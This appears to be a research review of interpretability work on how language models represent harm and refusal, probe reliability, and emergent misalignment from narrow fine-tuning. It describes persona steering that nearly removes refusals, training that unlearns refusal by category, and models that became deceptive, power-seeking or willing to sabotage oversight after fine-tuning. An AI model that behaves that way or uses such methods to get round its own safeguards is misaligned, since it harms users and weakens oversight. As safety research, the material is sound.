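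The separation between harmfulness and refusal also depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions were most similar around layer 12 of 32 and nearly perpendicular in some late layers, so a single cosine, such as the 0.1 for Llama 2, can't describe a whole model. Weak alignment also seems to occur in conversations that lead up to a harmful request over several turns, where *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found it. But that paper compared harmfulness with directions for whether an attack succeeds, which only partly reflect refusal.

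Chua and colleagues then trained the models to activate both directions together on harmful requests. The average success rate of four attacks fell from 43% to 9% in Llama and from 63% to 13% in Qwen. Ordinary refusal training on the same prompts reduced it to 16% in Llama and 26% in Qwen. It also raised Llama's refusal rate on benign XSTest prompts from 11% to 24%, while the new method lowered that rate to 3.5%. These results suggest that a weak link between recognising harm and refusing it contributes to the failures. However, the new method also penalised changes to the model's answers to benign prompts, which ordinary refusal training did not, and this may explain some of the difference in results.

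### What refusal depends on

Recognition and refusal also seem to rely on different parts of the network. Besides attention, each layer has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compared what the two add to the residual stream in 18 pairs of models, each consisting of a base model and its instruction-tuned version. They measured recognition with linear probes. For refusal, they converted the activation into scores z for possible next words and computed

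refusal evidence = log Σ exp(z of refusal words) − log Σ exp(z of compliance words)

A value of 2.3 means that the refusal words are together ten times as likely as the compliance words. The change in this value across an attention part or MLP shows how much that part pushes the model towards refusing. The researchers compared this change between harmful and harmless requests.

Weng and colleagues found that probes on attention outputs separated harmful from harmless prompts better than probes on MLP outputs in all 36 models, especially in early layers. Instruction tuning did not systematically improve recognition, but it strengthened the MLPs' push towards refusal in all 18 pairs of base and tuned models. The median share of that push from the last quarter of the network rose from 23% to 64%. The method could overstate the late layers' share, because reading next-word scores from an early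 layer may miss signals that the model has not yet turned into words. But this can't easily explain the increase, because they used the same method on the base models.

Models thus seem to learn to recognise harm largely during pretraining, while later training teaches them to act on that recognition. If so, a model could learn to distinguish many kinds of harm from ordinary text and then learn a single way to refuse them all. Weng and colleagues pooled the harms, so their results are compatible with this account but do not test it.

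Reblitz-Richardson asked which information a model uses when it refuses. The study compared refusal with moral judgement in OLMo-3-7B, using a subspace that separates moral from neutral text. It took 42 pairs of similar requests that call for opposite moral judgements, and swapped activations between the two requests in a pair, but only along a chosen number of directions in this subspace. It then measured how much of the effect of a full swap this reproduced:

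| Directions swapped | Share of effect on moral judgement | Share of effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

Once three directions had been swapped, swapping more increased the effect on judgement but not on refusal, and a single harm direction affected refusal about as much as the whole subspace did. Refusal in OLMo therefore seems to depend on a narrow signal of harm and not on most of what the model represents about right and wrong. However, the sample is small, and the 95% interval for the overall difference between judgement and refusal (−0.07 to 0.39) includes zero.

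In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, the swap reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement. Removing the refusal direction also lowered the accuracy of Llama's moral judgements from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions had almost no effect. Removing the refusal direction from OLMo changed its accuracy by only two points. Whether refusal is separate from judgement therefore depends on the model.

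Refusal also depends on factors unrelated to the request, such as the model's persona. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, steered two models towards a compliant persona and tested them on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, although 56% of its outputs were degenerate and only 42% actually bypassed refusal. Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate fell from 69% to 32%.

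Zhong and Li argue that the persona stops the model from expressing refusal in late layers, after the model has computed it. In their most striking result, removing the persona direction at layer 20 restored Llama's refusal rate to 96.8%, while removing a random direction at layer 22 left it at 1.6%. But they had also added the persona direction at layer 20, so removing it there mostly undid their own intervention. The layer 22 result is more informative because two layers had by then processed the steered activations. Removing the persona direction there restored refusal to 85.9%, which suggests that much of the information needed to refuse was still present.

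The persona and refusal directions had a cosine of −0.18 in Llama. Zhong and Li take this to rule out simple cancellation, but a strong enough push along such a direction can still remove a good deal of refusal. Either way, a change unrelated to any particular harm suppressed refusal across a varied set of harmful requests. One would expect this if different harms share the last steps towards refusal.

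*Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) describes a similar sequence. Early layers detect how harmful the prompt is, late MLPs carry that signal forward, and a small set of neurons in the final layer determines whether the model refuses or writes the harmful answer. A few late neurons may therefore control whether a model answers, while its ability to write the answer depends on the much more widely spread weights that Orgad and colleagues pruned.

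### What each study measured

Sorting the main studies by what they measured removes some of the apparent conflict:

| Study | What it measured | Where | What it found about separateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Recognition | Mainly attention outputs | Probes for 55 harms lie nearly along one line |
| Howard and colleagues | Recognition | Last token of the prompt | Probes can tell ten harms apart |
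| Park and colleagues | Recognition and refusal | Last token of the instruction | Some harms keep a harmful part of their own |
| Zhao and colleagues | Recognition and refusal | Last tokens of the instruction and prompt | Harmfulness varies by category more than refusal does |
| Joad and colleagues | Refusal | Last token before the answer | Directions differ but have similar effects |
| Arditi and colleagues | Refusal | Tokens after the instruction | One direction controls refusal (harms pooled) |
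| *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* | Refusal | Residual stream | Several independent directions (harms pooled) |
| Weng and colleagues | Recognition and refusal | Attention and MLP outputs | Different parts of the network do each (harms pooled) |
| Orgad and colleagues | Production | Individual weights | Pruning for one harm weakens the others |
| Ponkshe and colleagues | Compliance with harmful requests | Weight updates and activations | No subspace specific to safety (harms pooled) |

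The shared mechanism found by Orgad and colleagues is compatible with the evidence that models tell harms apart, because pruned models still recognise harmful requests even though they lose much of their ability to write harmful answers. A single refusal direction is also compatible with category-specific representations of harmfulness, since one decision can depend on many signals. Ponkshe and colleagues measured compliance, so their failure to find a safety subspace is only weak evidence about recognition.

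Shah and colleagues found almost no difference in direction between 55 harms, whereas Zhao and colleagues and Park and colleagues found differences between much broader categories. All three groups studied how models represent harmful requests, so the distinction between recognition, refusal and production can't explain why their findings conflict. They used different activations and different harmless baselines, which may explain part of the conflict.

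No one seems to have tested whether the independent refusal directions correspond to different harms, or tried pruning for one harm while protecting the others. Recognition and refusal may not be fully separate stages, since refusal and moral judgement are closely linked in Llama.

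## Whether probes read harm or only wording and topic

A probe that distinguishes requests about violence from requests about fraud may be detecting something other than harm. The two kinds of request contain different words, and if they come from different datasets, they probably also differ in length and phrasing. Any of these differences can make a probe accurate, and each also becomes part of a difference-of-means direction.

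### Probes that learned the form of a prompt

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested how much of harm probes' success comes from such differences. They trained probes on last-layer activations from seven instruction-tuned models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets.

The probes did much worse on new datasets. They had been trained to separate Alpaca's harmless instructions from harmful prompts in either the BeaverTails or the ForbiddenQuestions dataset. On harmful prompts from HarmBench and AdvBench, their accuracy fell to between 0% and 43%. The ForbiddenQuestions probe for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct recognised only 0.4% of the AdvBench prompts as harmful. Guessing would have got about half of them right, so the probe was relying on something that led it to label harmful prompts harmless.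 One likely candidate is sentence form, since AdvBench consists of instructions, like Alpaca, while the harmful training prompts were mostly questions.

To test this more directly, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. They then had it paraphrase the harmless prompts. A probe that reads harm should classify both the harmless prompts and their paraphrases as harmless. The table gives results for probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca.

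| Model | Accuracy on original data | Cleaned prompts flagged as harmful | Paraphrased prompts flagged as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 73.6% | 0.2% |

The probes flagged about three quarters of the harmless prompts that kept AdvBench's phrasing, but few of those that did not. They may have flagged some of the cleaned prompts for their odd wording, because GPT-4o had instructions to choose replacements that sounded like the original words. Paraphrasing may have made these prompts read more naturally, but odd wording is unlikely to explain such a large effect. Individual words mattered too, since the probes wrongly flagged 40 to 80% of the harmless XSTest prompts, which contain alarming words.

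These results show what the probes learned, but the models may represent much more. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether prompts were harmful, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time on AdvBench and HarmBench. AdvBench and Alpaca differ so much in wording that a probe can separate them by wording alone. Classifiers that only counted words and word pairs were usually over 95% accurate on data of this kind.

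### Harm categories in an untrained model

Probes on Llama-3.1-8B's first layer were already 97.9% accurate on familiar data. An exploratory study of OLMo 3 7B followed seven BeaverTails categories through 39 checkpoints, from the random weights before any training to the finished Instruct model. The categories were discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. For each category, the researchers computed a difference-of-means direction at layer 15 from 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 harmless Alpaca prompts, then tested it on about 150 more of each.

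The AUROC was close to its ceiling almost from the start. An untrained network can separate the prompts because it gives every word its own random vector, so prompts with different words get different activations. Suppose, as a simplification, that a prompt's activation is the average of its word vectors. The direction for category k is then

vₖ = Σ [fₖ(w) − b(w)] e(w)

where the sum runs over all words w, fₖ(w) is the word's share of the category's text, b(w) is its share of the harmless text, and e(w) is its random vector. Random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the cosine between two categories depends almost entirely on how often they use the same words.

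For example, suppose a model represents prompts only by their word frequencies, with no representation of harm. The harmless prompts contain only the word "write". Violent prompts are half "how" and half "kill", theft prompts are half "how", a quarter "kill" and a quarter "steal", and privacy prompts are half "how" and half "address". If we subtract the harmless frequencies from those of each harm, the cosine similarity is 0.96 between violence and theft but 0.83 between violence and privacy. All the harms look similar because the same baseline was subtracted from each, and privacy looks like the outlier because of one word.

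The researchers had a language model reword the test prompts without changing their meaning, to reduce the influence of vocabulary. At early checkpoints, this lowered the AUROC for some categories from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8. These scores were still above the 0.5 expected from an untrained model, so the reworded prompts still contained cues unrelated to anything the model had learned. For violence and privacy, the AUROC stayed near its maximum even when the model's weights were random.

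The cleaned prompts from Wang and colleagues were a better control. When the researchers tested whether the directions could separate original AdvBench and HarmBench prompts from their cleaned versions, the untrained model scored near chance, and the score tended to rise during training. This is good evidence that the trained model represents something about the prompts' meaning. The early scores were high again with the paraphrased versions, which also differ from the originals in sentence structure.

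The category directions never merged into one. Violence and non-violent crime stayed close to the general harm direction throughout training, usually along with financial crime and drug abuse. Discrimination was further away, followed by hate speech and then privacy. But part of this arrangement already appeared with random weights, so finding it in a trained model is weak evidence that training taught the model to treat privacy as a separate kind of harm. The random-weight result also doesn't show that the trained model sorts harms only by vocabulary, because related harms tend to share words, and a model that understood them might arrange them similarly.

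Changes during training are more informative because the prompts stayed the same, so wording alone can't explain them. The largest change in how the categories were arranged came within the first 100,000 steps. Later, supervised fine-tuning moved privacy and hate speech somewhat closer to general harm. However, the directions for all seven categories changed at about the same times, and the average activation for harmless prompts shifted along with those for the harms. Much of the change was probably a general reorganisation of activation space rather than separate learning about each harm.

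### What each control rules out

It helps to split a category's average activation into parts. Let tₖ be the average for harmless prompts with the same topic and wording as harm k, s what the model adds for any harm, and rₖ what it adds for this harm in particular:

hₖ = tₖ + s + rₖ

Whether harms have separate representations, as harms, depends on rₖ. With b as the average for a shared set of harmless prompts, the usual comparisons give:

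| Comparison | What is left |
|---|---|
| Harm k with a shared harmless set | (tₖ − b) + s + rₖ |
| Harm j with harm k | (tⱼ − tₖ) + (rⱼ − rₖ) |
| Harm k with perfectly matched harmless prompts | s + rₖ |
| One matched direction with another | rⱼ − rₖ |

Comparing two harms directly removes the harmless baseline, and so removes the effect that made Shah and colleagues' 55 probes hard to interpret, but the two harms still differ in topic. A probe could distinguish violence from fraud perfectly even if rₖ were zero for every harm, just as it could distinguish cooking from chess. Only the last comparison isolates what is specific to each harm, and it needs a separate matched baseline for each category.

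Other controls address different alternatives:

| Control | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | Topic and phrasing that both prompts share | Words that regularly differ within pairs |
| Two harms compared directly | An effect of the harmless baseline | Topic and vocabulary |
| Untrained model | Patterns that come from the prompts alone | Learned knowledge of topics |
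| New datasets | Quirks of one dataset | Topics and words common to many datasets |
| Text-only classifier | Accuracy that the text alone could give | What the additional information is |
| Causal intervention | Information that has no effect on behaviour | A topic that affects behaviour |

### What differs between cannabis and tomatoes

A matched pair isolates harm only to the extent that its two prompts are alike in other respects. In one pair from Park and colleagues, both prompts ask for a plan for a hidden indoor growing operation, but the harmful one specifies "illegal cannabis" and the harmless one "heirloom tomatoes". Subtracting one prompt's activation from the other's should remove the parts that represent indoor growing, secrecy and the form of the request.

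The cannabis and tomato prompts differ in more than harm. Only one contains the word "illegal", so a probe could detect that word without representing why the request is harmful. The prompts also differ in topic, since cannabis is a drug and tomatoes are food, and a harmless question about drug policy would share the drug topic. Secrecy is more unusual for tomatoes than for an illegal crop, and the activations may reflect how unusual a sentence is. The model also refuses one prompt and answers the other.

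A stricter pair of prompts would both mention cannabis and differ only in whether the grower has a licence. Their wording would still have to differ by a word or two for one to be harmful and the other not.

Averaging over 100 pairs dilutes differences that appear in only a few of them, such as the mention of tomatoes, but it doesn't remove differences that recur. In the published examples, the harmful prompts contain words such as "stolen" and "infected", while the harmless ones contain "healthy", "clean" and "correctly". The resulting direction may therefore partly separate disapproving language from approving language. Subtracting the general harm direction should remove much of the difference that recurs across all categories, but not differences that recur within only one.

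### Good performance on new data can still depend on topic

Some harm probes do work on new datasets. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) computed directions from just 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts in 12 models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. The directions had an average AUROC of 0.982 on a test set that included HarmBench, JailbreakBench and harmless XSTest prompts, none of which had been used to fit them. Llorente-Saguer first removed final punctuation, because AdvBench prompts always end in a full stop and Alpaca's usually do not. Without that step, a classifier could separate the two almost perfectly by punctuation.

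The results probably differ from those of Wang and colleagues for several reasons. Llorente-Saguer used instructions for both the harmful and the harmless training prompts, so sentence form was less of a clue. The study also took the highest value of each entry across all tokens instead of reading only the last token. And AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks prompts, whereas accuracy also depends on the probe's cutoff for calling a prompt harmful, which can be wrong for a new dataset even if the ranking is good.

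A probe that generalises to new datasets may still be detecting topic rather than harm, because harmful prompts in different datasets tend to cover the same topics. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) adapted Llorente-Saguer's method to five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and tested it on pairs of harmful and legitimate requests about the same topic, such as deploying malware and analysing it after an attack. The AUROC fell from at least 0.996 on ordinary data to between 0.701 and 0.860 on the main set of 70 pairs. With thresholds carried over from the ordinary data, the probes caught 94 to 100% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69 to 99% of the legitimate ones.

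Within a pair, the harmful request still scored higher 83 to 93% of the time. The directions therefore capture some of the difference between harmful and legitimate requests, but differences between topics are large enough to mask it. When Schwarz instead trained probes on labelled pairs, the probes could tell the two kinds of request apart in all three models tested. The models represent more about harm than the usual directions capture, which is a reason for caution when drawing conclusions from the angles between those directions.

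Those angles also depend on which tokens researchers read. Llorente-Saguer computed one direction from the maximum over the tokens and another from the last token alone. In the same layer, the two were about 73 degrees apart, although each still classified prompts well when applied to the other kind of activation. Joad and colleagues' directions for hate speech and help with crimes were only about 23 degrees apart. Angles from studies that used different tokens are therefore not comparable.

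### Comparing probes with classifiers that see only the text

If a classifier without access to the model does as well as a probe, the probe's accuracy is weak evidence about the model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) makes this comparison with XSTest, which uses the same alarming words in harmful and harmless prompts. Tsatsos tested each probe on types of prompt absent from its training data. In four base models, the probes had an AUROC of 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier, so they were clearly detecting more than individual words.

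The probes' advantage over the text-only classifier was smaller on OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful. The probes scored 0.669 to 0.840, and the classifier scored 0.640. The probes flagged 29 to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful, compared with at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. They were therefore partly detecting whether a prompt sounds harmful.

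Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, used a more demanding comparison. They trained classifiers on word counts and also on sentence embeddings, which are vectors from a small separate model that represent the meaning of a text. They tested the classifiers on prompts reworded so that harmful requests looked harmless or harmless ones looked harmful. All the classifiers were trained on the same 2,000 examples of each class. The table gives median results over 15 models, using activations from the last token of the instruction.

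| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness detector | 0.65 |
| Word counts | 0.75 |
| Sentence embeddings, linear | 0.794 |
| Linear probe | 0.809 |

The linear probe captured more than vocabulary, but hardly more than a small model could extract from the same text. Its one clear advantage was on harmful requests framed with persuasive arguments, where its AUROC was 0.11 higher than the linear embedding classifier's.

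In this larger comparison, Llama Guard 3 ranked prompts better than the published detector in every model, including prompts with persuasive framing. This casts doubt on the earlier finding that the detector recognised persuasive requests far better than Llama Guard 3. But Mishra and colleagues did confirm that the information one can read from a model depends on the token. At the end of the instruction, the detector's scores depended little on whether the particular model would refuse, while just before the answer they closely followed that model's decision.

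### Which findings survive

These objections apply most strongly to Shah and colleagues' result. Their 55 probes may all detect the difference in form between harmful questions and Alpaca's instructions, as Wang and colleagues' failed probes seem to have done. That would also explain why the 55 probes transferred so poorly to new data.

Howard and colleagues found that models distinguish ten harms from one another. The finding is sound in that it does not depend on a harmless baseline, but topic alone could produce it, and the probes already did well in the model's first block. Testing probes on an untrained copy of the same model would show how much of that early success comes from the words in the prompts.

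The category residuals are stronger evidence, because Park and colleagues combined matched baselines with a causal test. Sentence form and dataset origin do not easily explain their results. The residuals with the largest effects may represent either harm or a topic that models associate with harm. The OLMo study can't settle which, because it found violence close to general harm and hate speech further away, while Park and colleagues combine violence and hate speech in one category.

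The concern that probes detect only wording and topic applies least to Orgad and colleagues' pruning results, because these are based on what the models could still write after pruning, not on probes. But they are evidence for a shared mechanism, and they are about producing harmful text rather than recognising it.

The least supported claim is that models represent each harm separately as a harm, beyond representing its topic. A fairly simple experiment would test this by training a probe to separate violence from fraud using only harmless text, such as news reports and history questions, and then applying it to harmful requests. If it worked as well as a probe trained on harmful requests, topic alone could explain the known ability of models to tell these harms apart.

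## Whether training on one harm changes behaviour on others

Training provides a test that doesn't rely on probes. If teaching a model to misbehave in one domain also makes it misbehave in another, the training must have changed weights that both behaviours depend on. To a first approximation, a training step that lowers the loss on bad answers in domain A changes the loss on bad answers in domain B by

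ΔL_B ≈ −η (∇L_A · ∇L_B)

where η is the size of the step and each gradient ∇L lists how strongly that loss responds to each weight. Bad answers in B become more likely when the dot product is positive.

For example, suppose a model's tendency to give bad medical advice is 3c + m and its tendency to give bad financial advice is 3c + f, where c, m and f are three weights. Training on bad medical advice raises c three times as fast as m. When c has risen by 3 and m by 1, the medical tendency has risen by 10 and the financial tendency by 9, even though the training data contained nothing about money. The model still has a separate weight, f, that affects only financial advice.

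This evidence is indirect because we can't tell from the spread what c represents. It might be harm, indifference to the truth, a villainous character or just a style of giving advice.

### From insecure code to bad advice

Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported the best-known case in February 2025 and describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with answers that contained security vulnerabilities and no explanation. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on held-out tasks. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to eight unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original GPT-4o never did. After the same fine-tuning, the rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

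Three controls help narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not misbehave in this way, so training on code in general does not explain the effect. Nor did models trained on the same insecure code when the user gave a legitimate reason for requesting it, which was a computer security class in the original paper, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intent behind the answers matters more than their content. The third control, a model trained to comply with harmful requests, did comply with them but did not show the same broad misbehaviour, whereas the insecure-code models typically still refused explicitly harmful requests.

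Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, replaced the code with three sets of text: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations for extreme sports. Misalignment rates reached 40%. A model with 14 billion parameters could reach that rate while 99% of its answers stayed coherent, so the misbehaviour was not a by-product of a damaged model. It also appeared in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, and after training that only added a matrix of rank one, the simplest kind, to a single weight matrix.

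### What differently trained models have in common

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for a common cause of emergent misalignment in models' activations. They computed the difference between one misaligned model's average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Adding this direction to the original model's activations made it misbehave, and removing it from models trained on other data made them behave better. Directions computed from different models mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8 with one another. The researchers found directions for particular kinds of misbehaviour alongside the general one.

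Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested a wider range of subjects in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight domains, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. In every domain, only the incorrect answers caused broad misbehaviour. To find out what had changed, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer. They ranked the features by how much more active each became on the test questions after fine-tuning, then steered the model with the top 1,000.

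The researchers call the feature with the strongest effect the toxic persona. In ordinary text, it responds mostly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misbehaviour, and subtracting it suppressed misbehaviour in models trained on bad advice and in the one trained on insecure code. They suggest that a model learns many characters during pretraining, and that training on bad answers strengthens a malicious one, along with its other habits, because such a character would give those answers. If so, training on bad car advice can lead a model to recommend a bank robbery because the same kind of person would do both, and the model may not need a shared concept of harm.

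However, the kinds of misbehaviour did not all increase together. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature could cause factual errors. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control or to violate privacy, and those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. Models that learned to cheat on programming tests scored 0% on the main misalignment test but became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight.

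In *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, Fierro and Roger (2026) compared changes in weights instead of activations. They found that the updates that cause emergent misalignment align with shared directions for misbehaviour in weight space. This agrees with the results from activations, but it does not show that blocking the shared part of the updates would stop misalignment from spreading.

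### Blocking the spread while keeping the narrow behaviour

Orgad and colleagues tested this by pruning weights before the harmful training. They fine-tuned a model on one of Turner and colleagues' three sets of bad advice, then used its answers to select weights by the same method as for harmful answers. They removed those weights from the original model, fine-tuned the pruned model on the same set or another, and counted coherent, misaligned answers unrelated to the training subject.

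Pruning substantially reduced emergent misalignment in all three models and for all three subjects. In most cases, pruning weights found using one subject also reduced the misalignment caused by another. Removing random weights of similar size had no such effect. Pruning usually reduced ordinary ability only slightly, but the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model became significantly worse at programming after pruning based on extreme sports.

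The pruned models still learned the narrow behaviour. A judge model rated from 0 to 10 how strongly answers to 1,000 training prompts showed that behaviour, such as bad medical advice. Models scored at most 0.54 before fine-tuning, and afterwards the pruned and unpruned models scored almost equally high. This was a strict test because it used the same examples that had determined which weights to remove. In terms of the example above, pruning seems to have disabled c and left m able to learn.

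By contrast, pruning the weights for harmful answers reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and by much less. Together with the control experiment by Betley and colleagues, this suggests that volunteering harm to someone who asked an innocent question is partly different from helping someone who asks for harm. Results from a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI never trained to refuse also support this. It scored 7% on the misalignment test because of bad behaviour in a few narrow areas, and became broadly misaligned only after the researchers trained it on incorrect answers.

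Emergent misalignment and compliance with harmful requests are not fully separate, since pruning for harmful answers did sometimes help. The toxic persona feature also activates strongly during attacks that ask a model to play a character. Still, emergent misalignment is weak evidence about whether requests for malware and hate speech depend on the same mechanism, because those requests test whether a model will comply.

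### Topic, task and format

Orgad and colleagues used three sets of training data, all consisting of advice, so the weights they identified may be common to bad advice and not to misbehaviour in general. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives a strong reason to take this possibility seriously. Li, Dai and colleagues computed misalignment directions as Soligo and colleagues did, but included training data in other formats. The table gives the average cosine across layers for two models with 32 billion parameters.

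| Model | Training data compared | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| OLMo 3.1 | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 | Bad medical advice and the same content written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes written as code | −0.12 |

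The directions are similar when the training data are in a similar format, and mostly differ otherwise. Putting the same content into code instead of conversation also cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average. The unpopular tastes in the third row, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, are harmless, so a model can evidently develop much the same direction without any harmful training data.

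Ablation confirmed that removing a direction found with one kind of training data may not reduce misalignment caused by another. OLMo trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.30%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. This result conflicts with the idea of a single direction for all misbehaviour. It doesn't conflict with the finding by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI that one feature matters in many models, because their models came from GPT-4o and subtracting a feature isolated by an SAE is a different intervention from removing an average difference.

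Li and colleagues argue that misbehaviour spreads to questions that resemble the training data. For each of 822 test questions, they measured the distance between the original model's activations and its average activations on the training prompts. After training, questions closer to that average tended to get more misaligned answers. The rank correlation between distance and misalignment averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Four models that the researchers instructed to be evil, without training them to be, showed no such pattern on average. If training had replaced the model's whole character, one would expect distance to matter about as little for the trained models.

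In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment spread more readily to new topics than to new tasks. They crossed three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarising), trained a model on bad answers in one of the 12 combinations, and tested it on all of them. A model trained to tutor badly in one subject, for instance, also tutored badly in others, but a model trained on bad critiques was much less misaligned as a tutor. They found the same pattern in an artificial language where they could control how similar the topics and tasks were.

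Lists of harms usually sort requests by topic, but models may generalise mainly by task. If so, training on medical requests may change behaviour on financial ones only because the model treats both as requests for advice. Fraud and malware could then seem closely connected in one experiment and unconnected in another, depending on whether the model had to give instructions, write code or summarise a text.

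### How often the spread occurs, and where it goes

Training a model on one narrow harm often does not make it misaligned more broadly. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced the original result in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models showed emergent misalignment consistently across random seeds. Misalignment appeared late in training, after the model had nearly finished learning the task, so stopping earlier would often have avoided it. Betley and colleagues were less optimistic about early stopping, because in their experiments the model kept improving at writing insecure code after misalignment had begun to rise. The difference may depend on how much of the narrow behaviour the trainer needs the model to learn.

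Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, compared eight open models on 13 training datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. They removed test items that belonged to the training subject. For each behaviour, they reported the rise in its rate as a share of the largest rise possible,

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the rate before training and r′ the rate after it. A behaviour that rises from 20% to 40%, for example, scores 0.25. The average across behaviours ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The second figure may say little about how Qwen represents harm, because the training method could change only part of that model's unusual architecture.

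The shift also varied between harms within each model. In Llama-3.3-70B, it was 0.446 for deception, 0.311 for abusive content and 0.275 for dangerous content, but only 0.080 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. No model exceeded 0.176 in that last category. Requests about hazardous weapons seem similar to other dangerous requests, so such a gap would be unexpected if a single shared disposition drove both. However, the scores also depend on the test questions, and one set may be harder to answer harmfully.

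A single misalignment rate hides most of this variation, so an experiment that reports only that rate can miss misbehaviour that has spread to one area and not to others. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of trained models with identical misalignment rates on the eight questions from Betley and colleagues. In 68% of the pairs, at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. Training on insecure code produced a rate of zero on those questions, averaged over the eight models, but shifted discrimination by 0.18.

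Some internal evidence suggests more sharing between harms. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared how training changed activations on the training prompts and on unrelated test prompts, and found moderate to high overlap between the changes. But this overlap may have nothing to do with harm, since any fine-tuning can shift a model's style across all prompts.

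### Teaching a model to answer one kind of harmful request

The experiments so far mostly test whether models misbehave when asked innocent questions. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) instead trained Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B to stop refusing one category of request, either cybersecurity or a broad category called safety. This comes closer to testing whether the harms themselves are connected. One method trained the models on harmful answers, and another only made their usual refusals less likely. The table gives refusal rates for Mistral with the first method.

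| Test category | Original | Trained to answer cybersecurity requests | Trained to answer safety requests | Trained to answer safety requests and refuse others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.0% | 7.5% | 17.0% | 99.0% |
| Safety | 94.0% | 75.0% | 25.8% | 27.7% |
| Bias | 96.5% | 90.5% | 45.0% | 96.0% |
| Toxicity | 100% | 100% | 93.0% | 97.5% |
| Medical and legal | 45.8% | 38.5% | 30.2% | 53.1% |
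| Privacy | 28.0% | 25.5% | 17.0% | 43.0% |
| Sensitive content | 22.8% | 22.8% | 8.7% | 22.8% |

Training on cybersecurity weakened refusals in the safety category but had little effect elsewhere. Training on safety weakened refusals in every category, most strongly in cybersecurity and bias. The second method, which needs no harmful answers, gave a similar pattern. Training on safety probably had wider effects partly because the category is broader, since its prompts came from four general benchmarks and may include several kinds of harm. It also seems to have weakened refusal in general, because Mistral's refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts fell from 42% to 17% after training on safety, but only to 37.5% after training on cybersecurity.

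The last column matters more for whether the harms are separate. When Mushtaq and colleagues added examples of refusals from the other categories to the training data, Mistral refused those categories about as often as it had originally, or more often, while still answering most safety requests. This is the training equivalent of the missing pruning experiment, which would target one harm and protect the rest. The result suggests that the harms interfere by default but that training can largely separate them, at least in this model. Recovery was incomplete in Qwen, where the refusal rate returned to 75% for cybersecurity (originally 93%) and 85% for bias (originally 100%).

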